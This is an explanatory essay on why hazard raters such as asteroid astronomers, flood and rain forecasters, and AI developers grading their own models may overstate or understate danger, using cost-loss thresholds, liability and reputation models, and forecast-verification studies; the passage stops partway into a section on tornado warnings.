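# Why hazard raters overstate danger, and when that bias outweighs the pressure to understate it

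## What counts as over-rating a hazard?

A hazard rating is a judgement of how likely some harm is, how bad it would be, or both, expressed as a probability, a colour or a numbered level that other people can act on. Weather services rate storms, volcano observatories rate volcanic unrest, doctors rate the chance that chest pain is a heart attack, and credit agencies rate the risk that a borrower will default. Since 2023, some AI developers have also rated their own models for the catastrophic harm those models might make possible. All of these raters make mistakes, and some have reasons to err more often in one direction than the other.

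Over-rating means assigning a higher hazard level or probability than the evidence and a sound decision rule support, and under-rating means assigning a lower one. The evidence shows how likely the harm is, and the decision rule sets how likely it must be to justify a high rating. Many complaints about alarmist forecasters come from people who consider neither and judge a rating by whether the harm occurred.

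### Levels and the duties attached to them

Asteroids are a good example because astronomers publish impact probabilities while they are still collecting data, and better data often settle within weeks whether an asteroid will hit. The Torino scale, which astronomers adopted in 1999, runs from 0 (virtually no chance of a collision) to 10 (certain global catastrophe). An asteroid's rating depends on both the probability of an impact and the energy it would release (Rayl, 2005, *Astronomers Revise Torino Scale Asteroid Advisory System*). Levels 8 to 10 are only for certain collisions, but in December 2004 astronomers rated one asteroid at Level 4 based on about a 2% chance of impact.

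In late December 2024 a telescope in Chile detected 2024 YR4, an asteroid 40 to 90 metres wide with a small chance of striking Earth in December 2032. According to the International Asteroid Warning Network's *Final Notification* (2025), the estimated chance of impact rose from 1.2% on 27 January to 3.1% on 18 February. Five days later it was 0.004%. The asteroid's rating on the Torino scale dropped from Level 3 to Level 0.

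The early numbers had consequences because official responses depend on the probability of impact. SMPAG, an advisory group of space agencies, set the thresholds in *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* (2018). If an object more than 10 metres across has more than a 1% chance of impact, the network must issue a warning. If the object is over 50 metres and could hit within 50 years, space agencies should also start planning missions at that probability. Emergency planning on the ground starts at 10%, if the impact is less than 20 years off. According to the Global Challenges Foundation, a non-profit that works on global catastrophic risks, 2024 YR4 was the first asteroid to trigger a formal notice to every UN member state.

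An attached obligation is a burdensome duty that a higher rating triggers. A hurricane warning may oblige a mayor to evacuate a town, and a diagnosis may oblige a hospital to operate. Until February 2026, the safety policy of Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, required the company to upgrade its safeguards once a model reached certain capability thresholds. The rating threshold is the probability at which the higher rating begins, and much of the argument over hazard ratings is about where to set it.

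The harmless path of asteroid 2024 YR4 is not evidence that astronomers over-rated it. The European Space Agency's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) describes the rise and fall of the impact probability as a well-understood pattern. Early observations leave a wide band of possible orbits. As the band narrows, Earth takes up a growing share of it while Earth remains inside it, so the probability rises. Usually, the band then stops including Earth and the probability falls sharply. Richard Binzel, who created the Torino scale, told Rayl that reporters tend to call it an error when a 1-in-50 chance of impact goes away, but that "it's not a mistake at all".

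### Misses, false alarms and calibration

A warning service's decision to warn or not has four possible outcomes. The service is correct if it warns and the harm occurs (a hit), or if it doesn't warn and no harm occurs. The two errors are the miss, a real hazard that got a low rating or no warning, and the false alarm, a high rating or warning for a hazard that does not occur.

Two fractions summarise the errors. Probability of detection is the share of real events that the service warned of, or, in the formula from Newcastle University's *Contingency Table*, a teaching page on flood alarms, hits divided by hits plus misses. The false alarm ratio is the share of warnings issued that are false alarms. Take an invented river service that makes a forecast every day for ten years. Twenty floods come, and it warns of 15 of them. It also issues 30 warnings that no flood follows. Its probability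 of detection is 15/20, or 75%, and its false alarm ratio is 30/45, or 67%. (Some writers use "false alarm rate" for the share of quiet days that drew a warning, which for this service is under 1%. The two are easy to mix up.)

A service can always raise its probability of detection by warning more often. *Common Verification Methods*, a text on checking weather forecasts, gives the example of making every forecast of extreme cold ten degrees colder, which would eliminate most missed cold snaps but cause many more false alarms. A high probability of detection therefore doesn't prove that a service is skilled, nor does a high false alarm ratio prove that it is alarmist.

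Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives harm a 30% chance, it follows about 30% of the time. If she issues 100 warnings, each with a true 30% chance of harm, about 70 should be false alarms. If the occasions are independent, a count anywhere between roughly 61 and 79 would be unremarkable. A forecaster who gave the same 100 warnings and had only 40 false alarms would have been understating the danger.

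One false alarm is therefore weak evidence of over-rating. Suppose the rater gives hazards a 30% chance each, and a critic suspects the real chance is 10%. A false alarm has a 70% probability if the rater is right and a 90% probability if the critic is, so an onlooker who thought them equally likely to be right should now give the critic only a 56% chance. Ten false alarms in a row would raise the odds to about twelve to one in the critic's favour.

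Rare hazards seldom allow that kind of test. When astronomers warn of a 3% chance that an asteroid will hit, it should miss 97 times in 100, but they have issued very few such warnings. When the harm has never happened, there is no record to count, so a critic has to examine what the rater knew at the time and how the rater reasoned from it. One example is Anthropic's decision in May 2025 to apply its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards to a model before establishing that the model needed them.

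### When a small chance is enough

How likely must a harm be before it is worth protecting against? Let protection cost C and avert a loss L. Someone who protects pays C whatever happens. Someone who goes without pays L with probability p, which averages out at pL. Protection is the cheaper course when pL is greater than C, that is, when

p > C/L.

Meteorologists know this as the cost-loss rule. With C = 1 and L = 10 the threshold is 10%, so acting on an 11% chance is sound. Over 100 such occasions protection costs 100 in all, and going without costs about 110. On 89 of those occasions the harm never arrives and the protection looks like a waste of money. It was the right policy anyway. (L here is the loss that protection actually prevents. If sandbags stop only half the damage, L halves and the threshold doubles.)

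In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith (2004) apply the rule to Aesop's shepherd boy. Six villagers who drop their work for an hour at $10 each lose $60, and a wolf that takes three sheep at $200 each costs them $600. The ratio of cost to loss is 0.1, so the boy was right to shout if he thought there was at least a 10% chance of a wolf. If he followed that policy, up to 90% of his alarms could be false even if his probabilities were perfectly reliable. The villagers in the fable gave up on him when around 67% of his alarms had been false.

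The 90% figure assumes that every warning sits right at the threshold. If the probabilities were instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, the same policy would give a false alarm ratio of 45%. So the false alarm ratio alone isn't enough to infer a rater's threshold. But each heeded warning costs C and each hit saves L, so heeding warnings is worthwhile only if the share of hits among them is greater than C/L. A false alarm ratio above 90% over a long run of cries would therefore be real evidence of over-rating, because the villagers would have been better off never listening.

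The rule minimises average loss, but some people care more about avoiding ruin. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, considers a month of daily forecasts for a hazard such as frost. The hazard occurs one day in thirty on average, protection costs a tenth of the loss, and the forecasting system has moderate skill. By his formulas, the setting with the lowest average loss produces about three warnings a month, of which about 84% are false alarms. The setting that best limits the damage in a bad month produces about seven, of which about 90% are false alarms.

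On the same figures, the bad-month setting costs almost exactly as much, on average, as never protecting at all. A user who could not survive a bad month might still reasonably choose that setting, and a rater who served that user would not be over-rating. But justifying the setting requires an argument that a bad month could ruin the user, and "better safe than sorry" doesn't establish that.

A "sound decision rule" does not always set the warning threshold at C/L. If false alarms make people stop listening, the best threshold is higher, because ignored warnings protect no one. Roulston and Smith model this by assuming that a larger share of people comply when the threshold is higher. In their simplest version, the best threshold is about 58% even when protection costs next to nothing. They acknowledge that the true link between false alarms and compliance is poorly understood, and for rare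 events with users who are very intolerant of false alarms, they find that raising the threshold saves less than 5%.

### Caution is not the same as over-rating

In the river example, suppose that sandbagging the town costs 1 and prevents a loss of 10. Three different habits will lead the residents to sandbag for floods that mostly do not come.

Overstating a hazard's probability and setting the rating threshold too low are both forms of over-rating. A forecaster who believes the chance of a flood is 4% but says 15% has overstated the probability. If she says 4% but the town's rules rate the flood hazard "high" at 3%, the threshold is too low, because a 4% chance of losing 10 is an expected loss of only 0.4, less than the 1 that sandbags cost. If she believes the chance is 11%, says 11%, and recommends sandbags, she is being reasonably cautious by acting early when the stakes are high.

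The three look much alike to someone on the riverbank. If a forecaster says 15% when she means 4%, people can detect it from a record of her stated probabilities, because floods will follow far fewer than 15% of those statements. They cannot detect a bad threshold this way, since the probabilities behind it are accurate, so somebody has to work out what the sandbags and the floods cost.

Overstating the probability is arguably the worse habit, because other people use the same number for their own decisions. A forecaster who reports a 4% chance of flooding as 15%, to make one town's decision for it, can also mislead people downstream. A warehouse owner there should leave his stock in place at either probability, because moving it would cost half as much as a flood would destroy. But a farmer who would spend 12% of his potential loss to move his cattle should leave them where they are at 4%,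 and will move them if he hears 15%.

*The Perils of Prudence* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1986) made the general case against this. It criticized the US Environmental Protection Agency, whose cancer-risk assessors chose a cautious assumption at each step of a long calculation. Each choice looked prudent on its own, but the errors multiply. If a risk is the product of five independent factors and the assessor doubles each one, the result is 32 times too high. The exaggeration also varies between hazards. Suppose chemical A is twice as dangerous as chemical B, and assessors overestimate A by a factor of two and B by a factor of ten. B now looks two and a half times as dangerous as A, and a regulator who acts on the figures will make people less safe.

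Their remedy was to report the expected value and apply caution when making the decision. If scientists give 90% odds that a chemical's cancer risk is 1 in 100,000 and 10% odds that it is 1 in 10,000, the expected risk is about 2 in 100,000. That is a fifth of the cautious estimate but nearly double the most likely one. A rater who allows for the chance of being badly wrong will therefore often give an estimate above the "best guess" without over-rating the hazard. Nichols and Zeckhauser argue that if society dreads cancer more than other deaths, it should give more weight to preventing cancer without changing the estimated probability. The European Commission's *Commission adopts Communication on Precautionary Principle* (2000) similarly assigns the precautionary principle mainly to risk managers and distinguishes it from the caution scientists apply in assessing data.

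Not all forecasters talk this way. According to a guide to forecast verification from CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research body, "deliberate overforecasting" of a rare event, such as fog at an airport, may be justified when a miss is very costly. Whether this counts as over-rating depends on what the forecaster tells the airport. A forecaster who predicts "fog" whenever its chance passes 10% may just be applying the cost-loss rule, but telling the airport that the chance is 60% while believing it to be 10% would be over-rating.

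A bare "fog" or "Level 3" does not show which of these the rater has done. Roulston and Smith point out that anyone who issues a yes-or-no forecast has already made assumptions about users' costs and their tolerance for false alarms. They would have forecasters publish probabilities and let others decide. Many raters cannot do that, because the level itself triggers the evacuation or the stronger security.

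A rater who also has to pay for those measures is tempted to under-rate the hazard. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026 partly because the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, since doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause.

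## Why would a rater gain from rating too high?

A flood forecaster usually doesn't pay for the town's sandbags or own the house that floods. She may lose her job if the river floods without a warning, but she may get some angry letters if the town sandbags for nothing. A high rating can therefore be worthwhile for her at a different probability of flooding than for the town, even if she is competent and doesn't want to mislead anyone.

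### The rater's own threshold

Let p be the probability of harm as the forecaster honestly sees it. If she rates the hazard high, she bears k, her own share of the attached obligations, whatever happens next. With probability 1 − p no harm follows, and then she also pays f, the penalty for a false alarm. A high rating therefore costs her, on average,

k + (1 − p)f.

A low rating costs her nothing unless the harm occurs. If it does, there is a chance q that someone traces the miss to her, and then she pays m. On average that comes to

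pqm.

The high rating is cheaper for her when k + (1 − p)f is less than pqm. Collecting the terms in p gives k + f < p(qm + f), so she chooses the high level when

p > (k + f)/(qm + f).

The cost-loss rule sets the users' threshold at C/L. A rater whose own threshold is lower over-rates every hazard whose probability falls between the two, and she under-rates those hazards if her threshold is higher. The thresholds match for a fruit grower who forecasts frost for his own orchard. He pays the whole cost of protection (k = C), suffers the whole loss from a miss (m = L and q = 1), and faces no criticism for a false alarm (f = 0), so his threshold as a rater is also C/L.

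For everyone else, it depends on the numbers. Suppose C/L is 0.10 and being blamed for a miss is 49 times as bad for the forecaster as being blamed for a false alarm (f = 1, m = 49).

| Her share of the obligations (k) | Chance a miss is traced to her (q) | Her threshold | Against the users' 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2% | over-rates |
| 4 | 1 | 10% | no bias |
| 9 | 1 | 20% | under-rates |
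| 0 | 0.1 | about 17% | under-rates |

Under the incentives in the top row, a forecaster who sees a 5% chance of flood loses 0.95 on average by rating it high and 2.45 by rating it low, so she rates it high. Over 100 such forecasts, the town spends 100 on sandbags to prevent losses of about 50. If the town sees only the level, she has in effect set the rating threshold too low. If the town sees a probability and acts at 10%, she has to report her 5% as at least 10% to get it to act.

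The forecaster's skill and the penalty for a miss are the same in all four rows. The rows differ in how much of the bill she pays and how likely a miss is to be traced to her. When she pays none of the bill, she starts to under-rate once fewer than about 18% of misses would be traced to her. When both pressures towards a low rating are combined, with k = 9 and q = 0.1, the formula gives a threshold above 100%, so she would not rate even a certain flood as high. A high rating would cost her 9, while a low one would cost her 4.9 on average.

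The model makes several assumptions that real cases can break:

- She cares only about her average cost. A forecaster with one career to lose may fear a single large penalty more than its average suggests.
- A hit earns her nothing. Public gratitude for good warnings would lower her threshold further.
- The penalty for a false alarm is the same each time. A tenth false alarm in a row probably costs more than the first.
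- Everyone can tell a hit from a false alarm. If the sandbags work so well that the town stays dry, some residents will conclude that there was no danger.
- The penalty for a miss doesn't depend on what she knew. She pays 49 whether the flood had looked 1% likely or 60% likely.

The last assumption matters most because negligence law is supposed to work differently, with courts punishing forecasters for carelessness but not for bad luck.

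### Liability when nobody knows the standard

Courts find it hard to make that distinction once they know what happened. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) asked people whether a city should hire tenders to watch a bridge over the winter in case of a flood. The city was required to take the precaution if the chance of a flood was above 10%. According to Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past*, 24% of those judging in advance said the city should hire the tenders, compared with 56.9% of those who knew that a flood had come, even though the experimenters had told some of the second group to guard against hindsight.

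On those figures, about a third of jurors would condemn a decision they would have approved beforehand. A forecaster can therefore still be blamed for a low rating that was sound when she gave it. Hindsight might also make false alarms look foolish, which the experiment did not test, but a false alarm usually leaves fewer people with an injury to sue over.

Even a court free of hindsight can distort people's precautions if nobody can predict what standard it will apply. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, showed that this uncertainty gives people reasons to take too much care as well as reasons to take too little. One of their examples is a railway whose sparks may set fire to neighbouring fields.

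In a version of the railway example with invented numbers, a fire would do $1 million of damage, and the best yearly fire risk for everyone combined is 10%. At that level, cutting the risk by one more percentage point would cost the railway about $10,000, the same amount it would save the neighbours. The court will set a maximum acceptable risk, equally likely to be anywhere from 5% to 15%. If the railway's risk is above that maximum and a fire occurs, the railway pays for all the damage.

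At a 10% risk, the railway has a 50% chance of being over the line, so its expected bill is half of $100,000, or $50,000. If it cuts the risk to 9%, its chance of being over the line falls to 40% and its expected bill to $36,000. It saves $14,000 by spending about $10,000, so it will take more care than it should. The court in this example is unbiased, since its line is as likely to be too strict as too lax.

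The general condition has the same two parts. Let x be the level of risk and x* the best level. L(x) is the expected harm, F(x) is the chance that the court finds x too high, and a prime marks how fast a quantity rises with x. The railway takes too much care when

[1 − F(x*)]L′(x*) − F′(x*)L(x*) < 0.

The first term reflects the chance of escaping liability, which weakens the incentive to be careful. The second reflects how each extra bit of care raises the chance of not paying any damages. Calfee and Craswell found that the second effect is often larger when a small violation exposes someone to full damages, and that risk aversion strengthens it.

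Uncertainty can just as well lead to too little care. Suppose the court charges the railway only for the risk above the permitted level, not for the whole fire. Cutting the risk from 10% to 9% then lowers the expected bill from $12,500 to $8,000. Saving $4,500 doesn't justify spending $10,000, so the railway leaves its engines as they are. The same happens under full damages if half the fires the railway causes can't be traced to it, because the $14,000 saving shrinks to $7,000. The railway's chance of escaping liability this way doesn't depend on how careful it is, so that chance gives it no reason to take more care.

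A hazard rater faces a similar choice when she decides how large a danger must be before she warns about it. If a court might consider a 5% chance too large to ignore, and would then hold her responsible for everything that followed, she has a reason to warn at 3%. (Defensive medicine, in which doctors order tests to avoid lawsuits, is the best-known suspected example.) But if victims seldom sue, or seldom learn that anyone rated the hazard, legal uncertainty gives her more reason to stay quiet.

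### Honest advisers who fear looking biased

Even a rater who can't be sued wants people to believe her next rating. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, analysed how that wish can make an honest adviser distort her advice. In his opening example, a social scientist has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. She isn't racist, but advising against the policy would make the policymaker more inclined to think she is, and he would then discount her advice on other subjects. She may recommend the policy to keep her influence.

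In the model, an adviser sees an imperfect signal of the state of the world, and a decision maker must act on what she tells him. A "good" adviser shares his goals, while a "bad" one always pushes for the same answer. Applied to hazards, suppose the decision maker thinks there is a 50% chance that his adviser is an alarmist who always warns, and that her signals are right 75% of the time. By Bayes' rule, if she warns and the harm occurs, his confidence that she is unbiased falls from 50% to 43%. If she warns and nothing happens, it falls to 20%. If she gives the all-clear, it rises to 100%, because an alarmist never gives one.

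An honest adviser who warns of danger loses credibility even when she turns out to be right. So when she sees danger, she must weigh the good a warning would do now against the influence she would lose later.

In that example, concern for reputation leads to under-rating because people suspect the rater of alarmism, but it leads to over-rating when they suspect the rater of understating danger. A mine inspector whom miners think is too friendly with the owner, for instance, can show his independence by rating a doubtful shaft as dangerous. Credit rating agencies are a natural test of this effect, since many of them take fees from the borrowers they rate.

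Morris also found that shaded advice loses information but does not bias decisions on average, because the decision maker knows why the adviser might shade her report and allows for it. If inspectors call nearly every shaft dangerous, the miners learn little from the word and go back to what they believed before. But when a rating automatically triggers a duty, nobody makes that allowance. If a rule closes any shaft rated dangerous, an inflated rating closes a safe shaft.

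The theory has other limits. Concern for her reputation can keep an adviser truthful if she can later prove what signal she saw. Truthful advice can also survive in a simple version of the model where people suspect bias in both directions. Concern for reputation can also restrain biased advisers and help expose them. It does the most damage when the current decision matters little compared with later ones, which suggests that an adviser is more likely to shade a routine rating than one on which many lives depend. Chen and Ishida (2015), in *Careerist experts and political incorrectness*, extended Morris's analysis and found circumstances in which unbiased experts take the unpopular side because of their reputations. Knowing which bias the audience suspects is therefore not always enough to predict which way an honest expert will lean.

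### Avoiding blame

Political scientists have a simpler explanation for the high penalty on misses, which is that people notice losses more than gains. Weaver (1986) argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* that this sensitivity among voters makes politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about winning credit for popular ones. He listed their strategies for avoiding blame, which include finding scapegoats, passing the buck and giving up discretion even when using it could win them credit.

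Hazard ratings can help officials avoid blame. A forecaster who issues a warning leaves the next decision to the mayor, and if the mayor does nothing, the mayor takes the blame for any harm. A mayor with a fixed rule of evacuating on a red warning can attribute the evacuation to the rule. Together, the forecaster and the mayor can cause an evacuation that neither would have defended on its merits. A defensive rating is one chosen to protect the rater from blame or liability rather than to inform its users.

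Some evidence suggests that officials face this lopsided treatment. The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants — but not so keen on praise* describes research by Poul Nielsen and Don Moynihan, which found that performance data made elected officials more willing to hold bureaucrats responsible, but only when performance was poor. That fits the assumption that a forecaster gets no reward for a hit.

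However, politicians may misjudge what deflecting blame achieves. In survey experiments, Miller and Reeves (2022, *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?*) found that elected executives who accepted blame during a crisis kept more public support than those who deflected it. If that holds for appointed raters, some of them are protecting themselves against a smaller penalty than they expect. They would still rate too high, because they set their threshold according to the penalty they expect.

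Fear of blame can also make officials do nothing. Battini and Decarolis, in *Defensive Administration*, describe public officials who avoid useful decisions, or make none, because they fear personal losses. An official who must sign an expensive evacuation order may risk more personally by signing than by waiting. In the model, that official has a high k or a high f, and the cautious choice for him is a low rating.

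In *C. Y. A.* (short for "cover your ass"), Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018) surveyed 950 managers in a large German public administration about how often they made self-protective decisions. They defined a decision as defensive when a manager believes one option is best for the organisation but deliberately picks another for self-protection. They asked each manager how many of their ten most important decisions in the past 12 months had a defensive component.

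The average answer was 2.5. About 80% of the managers reported at least one defensive decision, and 17% said at least half of their decisions were defensive. Managers whose teams dealt with failure constructively, by looking for causes rather than a culprit, reported fewer defensive decisions (correlation −0.31). So did managers who spoke up more to their own superiors. Managers whose work was directly influenced by elected politicians reported no more than the rest, although some managers named politics as a cause.

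These numbers are rough. The administration had about 20,000 managers, but the invitation was sent down a chain of emails, and each superior decided whether to forward it. Artinger and colleagues estimate that between 1,500 and 2,700 people received it. They consider their results conservative, because superiors with something to hide may not have forwarded the email and people tend to under-report such behaviour. But managers read at the start of the question that defensive decisions are frequent, which may have encouraged them to report some. Decisions with "a defensive component" are also a broader category than deliberate choices of the second-best option.

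The survey also doesn't show that defensive raters exaggerate danger. In the examples managers gave, the most common motive was avoiding conflict with colleagues or subordinates (35%), followed by giving in to pressure from superiors (19%). To avoid a row, one manager kept a senior colleague who was harming the team. Another gave a job to a weaker internal candidate because superiors wanted it. Few managers mentioned legal consequences. A manager like the first might well rate the danger of a colleague's project too low.

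A later scenario experiment from the same group, reported in *Coping with uncertainty* (Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues, 2025), gives better evidence about causes. The 315 managers who took part made more defensive decisions when the imagined team was unsafe for people who admit mistakes and its leader also seemed inauthentic. An authentic leader offset the effect of an unsafe team. *The effects of public service motivation, risk propensity and risk perception* (2022) found no significant direct link between caring about the public and making defensive decisions among 144 German public financial managers, so caring may not be enough to prevent such decisions.

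### When a harsh penalty corrects neglect

A large penalty for misses does not necessarily make ratings too high. Raters also have reasons to neglect hazards, and the penalty may only offset them. Hood, whose book *The Blame Game* is about how officials avoid blame, also emphasises that blame is useful in institutions.

The formula shows how large the penalty should be. Setting the forecaster's threshold equal to C/L, with C/L = 0.10 and f = 1 as before, gives

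qm = 10k + 9.

If she bears none of the obligations and every miss is traced to her, the right penalty is 9, and a penalty of 49 is more than five times that. If her share of the obligations is 9, the right penalty is 99, and 49 is only about half of that. If she bears none of the obligations but only one miss in ten is traced to her, the right penalty is 90. Even if we know that forecasters lose their jobs over misses and are only scolded for false alarms, we can't tell which way they are biased without also knowing who pays for the precautions and how often misses come to light.

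The last case follows a traditional rule in the economics of law, which sets the penalty at the harm divided by the probability of punishment. If offenders are caught one time in ten, the penalty is ten times the harm. This rule can set damages too high. The railway had a 50% chance of liability, so the rule would double its damages. But the railway was already taking too much care, and by Calfee and Craswell's formula its damages should be cut by about a third. Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, later compared several systems of penalties and found that in some of them the best penalty is lower than the traditional rule implies, or could be either higher or lower.

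A penalty that corrects neglect in one place can cause over-rating in another. If a legislature sets the penalty at 90 because most misses stay hidden, a weather service whose every miss is reported on the evening news would have a threshold of about 1%. If the penalty is 99 because forecasters bear a large share of the costs, and the national government then offers to pay those costs, their threshold falls from 10% to 1% even though the penalty hasn't changed. The right threshold also depends on the hazard. A 2% threshold is right when protection costs a fiftieth of the loss, but far too low for floods where it costs a tenth.

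A court that could tell what the forecaster knew would avoid much of this difficulty. Suppose it punished a miss only when the chance of a flood, given the evidence at the time, was above 10%. However severe the penalty, she would gain nothing from a high rating when the chance was lower, so the penalty could be large enough to overcome neglect and make her warn above 10% without causing over-rating. Artinger and colleagues similarly recommend that employers reward good decision processes over good outcomes. But the jurors in the bridge experiment had a 10% standard to apply, and knowing about the flood still changed their answers. A forecaster who wants to be judged on what she knew needs a record, made before the flood, of her evidence and how she reached her rating.

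## Do rain forecasts and tornado warnings overstate the danger?

Weather forecasters leave a good record for judging hazard ratings fairly. They publish the chance of rain every day, and by evening a rain gauge shows whether it rained. A year of forecasts for a few dozen towns is enough to show whether it rains 20% of the time when the forecast is a "20% chance".

### The Weather Channel's wet bias

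In the mid-2000s, the chance of rain given by The Weather Channel, a US television network and website, did not always match how often it rained. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) compared about 169,000 of the company's forecasts with hourly records from nearby weather stations. The forecasts, copied from the company's website every day for 14 months, covered 42 places across the US and ranged from the same day to nine days ahead.

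When the site gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, rain fell 5.5% of the time. Its same-day forecasts averaged 23.2%, but it rained on only 18.0% of occasions. Meteorologists call this overstatement a wet bias. It was about 5 percentage points overall, 8.6 points from April to September, and 2.9 points in the colder half of the year.

Most of the exaggeration was in the low forecasts. Same-day forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated. The site gave a 20% chance of rain on 28% of same-day occasions, and those forecasts were 14.5 points too high. They added about 4 points to the average bias, or roughly four-fifths of it.

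The 20% figure would have misled only people whose threshold for acting lay between 5.5% and 20%, just as the inflated flood forecast misled the farmer but not the warehouse owner. For example, a house painter who loses $1,000 if rain ruins a job and $100 if he postpones it saves money by postponing only when the chance of rain is above 10%. Over a hundred days with a 20% forecast, he would postpone every time and lose $10,000 to avoid about $5,500 of ruined work.

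Bickel and Kim collected the same-day forecasts partway through the day and counted only rain that fell afterwards, so in the eastern states they checked fewer than the 12 daytime hours a forecast normally covered. If some of the forecasts still referred to the whole day, the true bias was smaller than measured. Next-day forecasts don't have this problem, and they were 3.4 points too high.

But the company's number for the day was the highest chance of rain in any single hour. The chance of rain at some point in the day is at least that high and usually higher, so perfect hourly forecasts would still have produced daily numbers that were too low.

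### Angry viewers or clumsy software?

The popular explanation is that forecasters overstate the chance of rain for commercial reasons. Curry (2012), in *The weatherman is not a moron*, reproduces parts of a magazine article by the statistician Nate Silver, who argued that people don't mind a nice day when rain was forecast but curse the forecaster when unexpected rain ruins their picnic. Bruce Rose, a former vice president of The Weather Channel, told Silver that if its forecasts had no bias, "we'd probably be in trouble". In a passage from his book that a reader posted on Econlib (2014), Silver calls the bias deliberate and writes that the company was willing to admit it.

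A rain forecaster is close to a pure case of a rater who gains from rating too high. Other people take the precautions, everyone notices when she fails to predict a shower, and a false alarm does her almost no harm. Most of the app users surveyed for *That's not what my app says* didn't consider a rain forecast wrong if they stayed dry, as long as it rained nearby.

The bias is concentrated in low probabilities, which also fits the commercial explanation. A 20% forecast looks correct if the day stays dry, so a forecaster who raises 5% to 20% gets some protection from complaints without seeming inaccurate. Raising 70% to 90% would be riskier, because people notice when a near-certain storm doesn't come.

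Bickel and Kim, also relying on information from Rose, explained it differently. The company's forecasters could change the chance of rain only by editing the description of the weather, for instance from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder". A program then made the smallest change to the underlying numbers that would fit the new description. A forecast counted as dry if the chance of rain was 29% or lower, and the program seemed to treat all chances in that range as nearly equal. If so, a 5% chance could become 20% without anyone intending it.

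Some of the evidence fits both explanations. The bias was worst in summer, when there were presumably more isolated thunderstorms for forecasters to add and more outdoor plans for rain to spoil. The forecasts for eight days ahead, which human forecasters rarely edited, were also 5.2 points too high, so forecasts can overstate rain on average even when no worried forecaster has adjusted them. But the forecasts for seven days ahead, also mostly unedited, were 1.5 points too low, and Bickel and Kim found that human editing introduced the bias into the low numbers at shorter range.

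There is better evidence that the company adjusted its numbers to suit its audience. It avoided forecasting a 50% chance of rain because it believed people would take 50% to mean the forecaster didn't know. In most of the US, where it rains on about one day in five, 50% is a strong statement. A company willing to change a forecast for that reason might well tolerate a wet bias too.

The two explanations are compatible. If the software had made forecasts too dry, viewers would have complained and someone would probably have fixed it. A fault that made forecasts too wet could last for years because nobody outside the company had much reason to object.

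### Other forecasters

A larger study suggests that the commercial explanation applies less widely. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, checked almost 13 million forecasts at 734 US weather stations from November 2008 to October 2010. They compared The Weather Channel with the National Weather Service, the US government's forecaster, and CustomWeather, a company that sells forecasts to other businesses. The figures below are the average forecast chance of rain minus how often it rained, in percentage points.

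| Forecaster | Next day, Oct–Mar | Next day, Apr–Sep | Three days ahead, Oct–Mar | Three days ahead, Apr–Sep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Weather Service | −1.7 | −3.0 | −5.0 | −6.0 |
| The Weather Channel | +3.2 | +0.6 | −2.0 | −2.6 |
| CustomWeather | −3.0 | −6.4 | −0.8 | −1.7 |

Most of these numbers are negative, meaning the forecasters understated the chance of rain. The Weather Channel's next-day forecasts still had a wet bias, but in the warm season it was only 0.6 points, down from 6.4 in the earlier study. Viewers presumably hadn't become more forgiving, so a change in software or procedures seems a more likely cause of the drop. However, the two studies covered different places, and the later one didn't test same-day forecasts, which had shown the largest short-range bias.

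The government's dry bias is partly a matter of presentation. The Weather Service's website didn't show a 0% chance of rain and usually didn't show 10% either, so Bickel and colleagues counted every blank as zero. Silver's book describes the service as well calibrated, with rain following 20% of its 20% forecasts. In the warm-season figures, next-day forecasts of 20% were indeed very close to right, but most of the service's other numbers failed a strict statistical test. (With so many forecasts, even a small error is enough to fail.)

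CustomWeather, a commercial firm, has no wet bias. This counts against the idea that selling forecasts leads to exaggeration, but it counts less against Silver's narrower claim that the bias grows as forecasts get closer to consumers. Evidence from local television supports Silver's claim. When meteorologists on Kansas City stations gave a 100% chance of rain, it stayed dry about a third of the time.

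Newer evidence from Britain covers forecasters without the same commercial motive. Rhodes, in *What a rain cloud really means on weather apps*, reports early results from a University of Reading study of two apps, one from the BBC and one from the Met Office, the national weather service. The apps rated rain more likely than not 17% of the time, and it rained 12% of the time. Rhodes takes this to mean the apps overestimated the chance of rain.

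Predicting rain more often than it falls might not mean that an app overstates the chance of rain. Suppose an app gives a 60% chance of rain on 17% of occasions and a 2% chance on the rest, and both probabilities are accurate. It would rate rain more likely than not 17% of the time, but it would rain only about 12% of the time. The study also covers a single site. In a separate two-week comparison of five apps, The Weather Channel was the most accurate, though two weeks is too short to measure a bias.

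Concern for their reputation can also lead public forecasters to play down a danger. In April 1997 the Weather Service predicted that the Red River would crest at 49 feet at Grand Forks, North Dakota, where the levees could hold back 52 feet. Judging by the service's past errors, there was about a 35% chance that the water would top the levees, but the forecasters emphasised the 49-foot figure and left out the uncertainty. The river reached 54 feet and damaged or destroyed more than three-quarters of the city's homes. The forecasters later told researchers they had feared that the public would lose confidence in a forecast that admitted doubt.

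### Separating skill from threshold in tornado warnings

Forecasters either issue a tornado warning or don't. The warning doesn't state a probability, so nobody can check how often a tornado followed a "20%" warning. If false alarms become more common, forecasters may have become more cautious or worse at telling dangerous storms from harmless ones.

Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, separate these possibilities with signal detection theory, a way of analysing yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty. In this model, each storm has a score for how strongly the evidence points to a tornado. Storms that produce tornadoes tend to score higher than those that don't, but the two groups' scores overlap. Skill is the distance between the groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations, and better radar or better science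 increases it. The threshold is the score at which a forecaster issues a warning, and she can change it without changing her skill.

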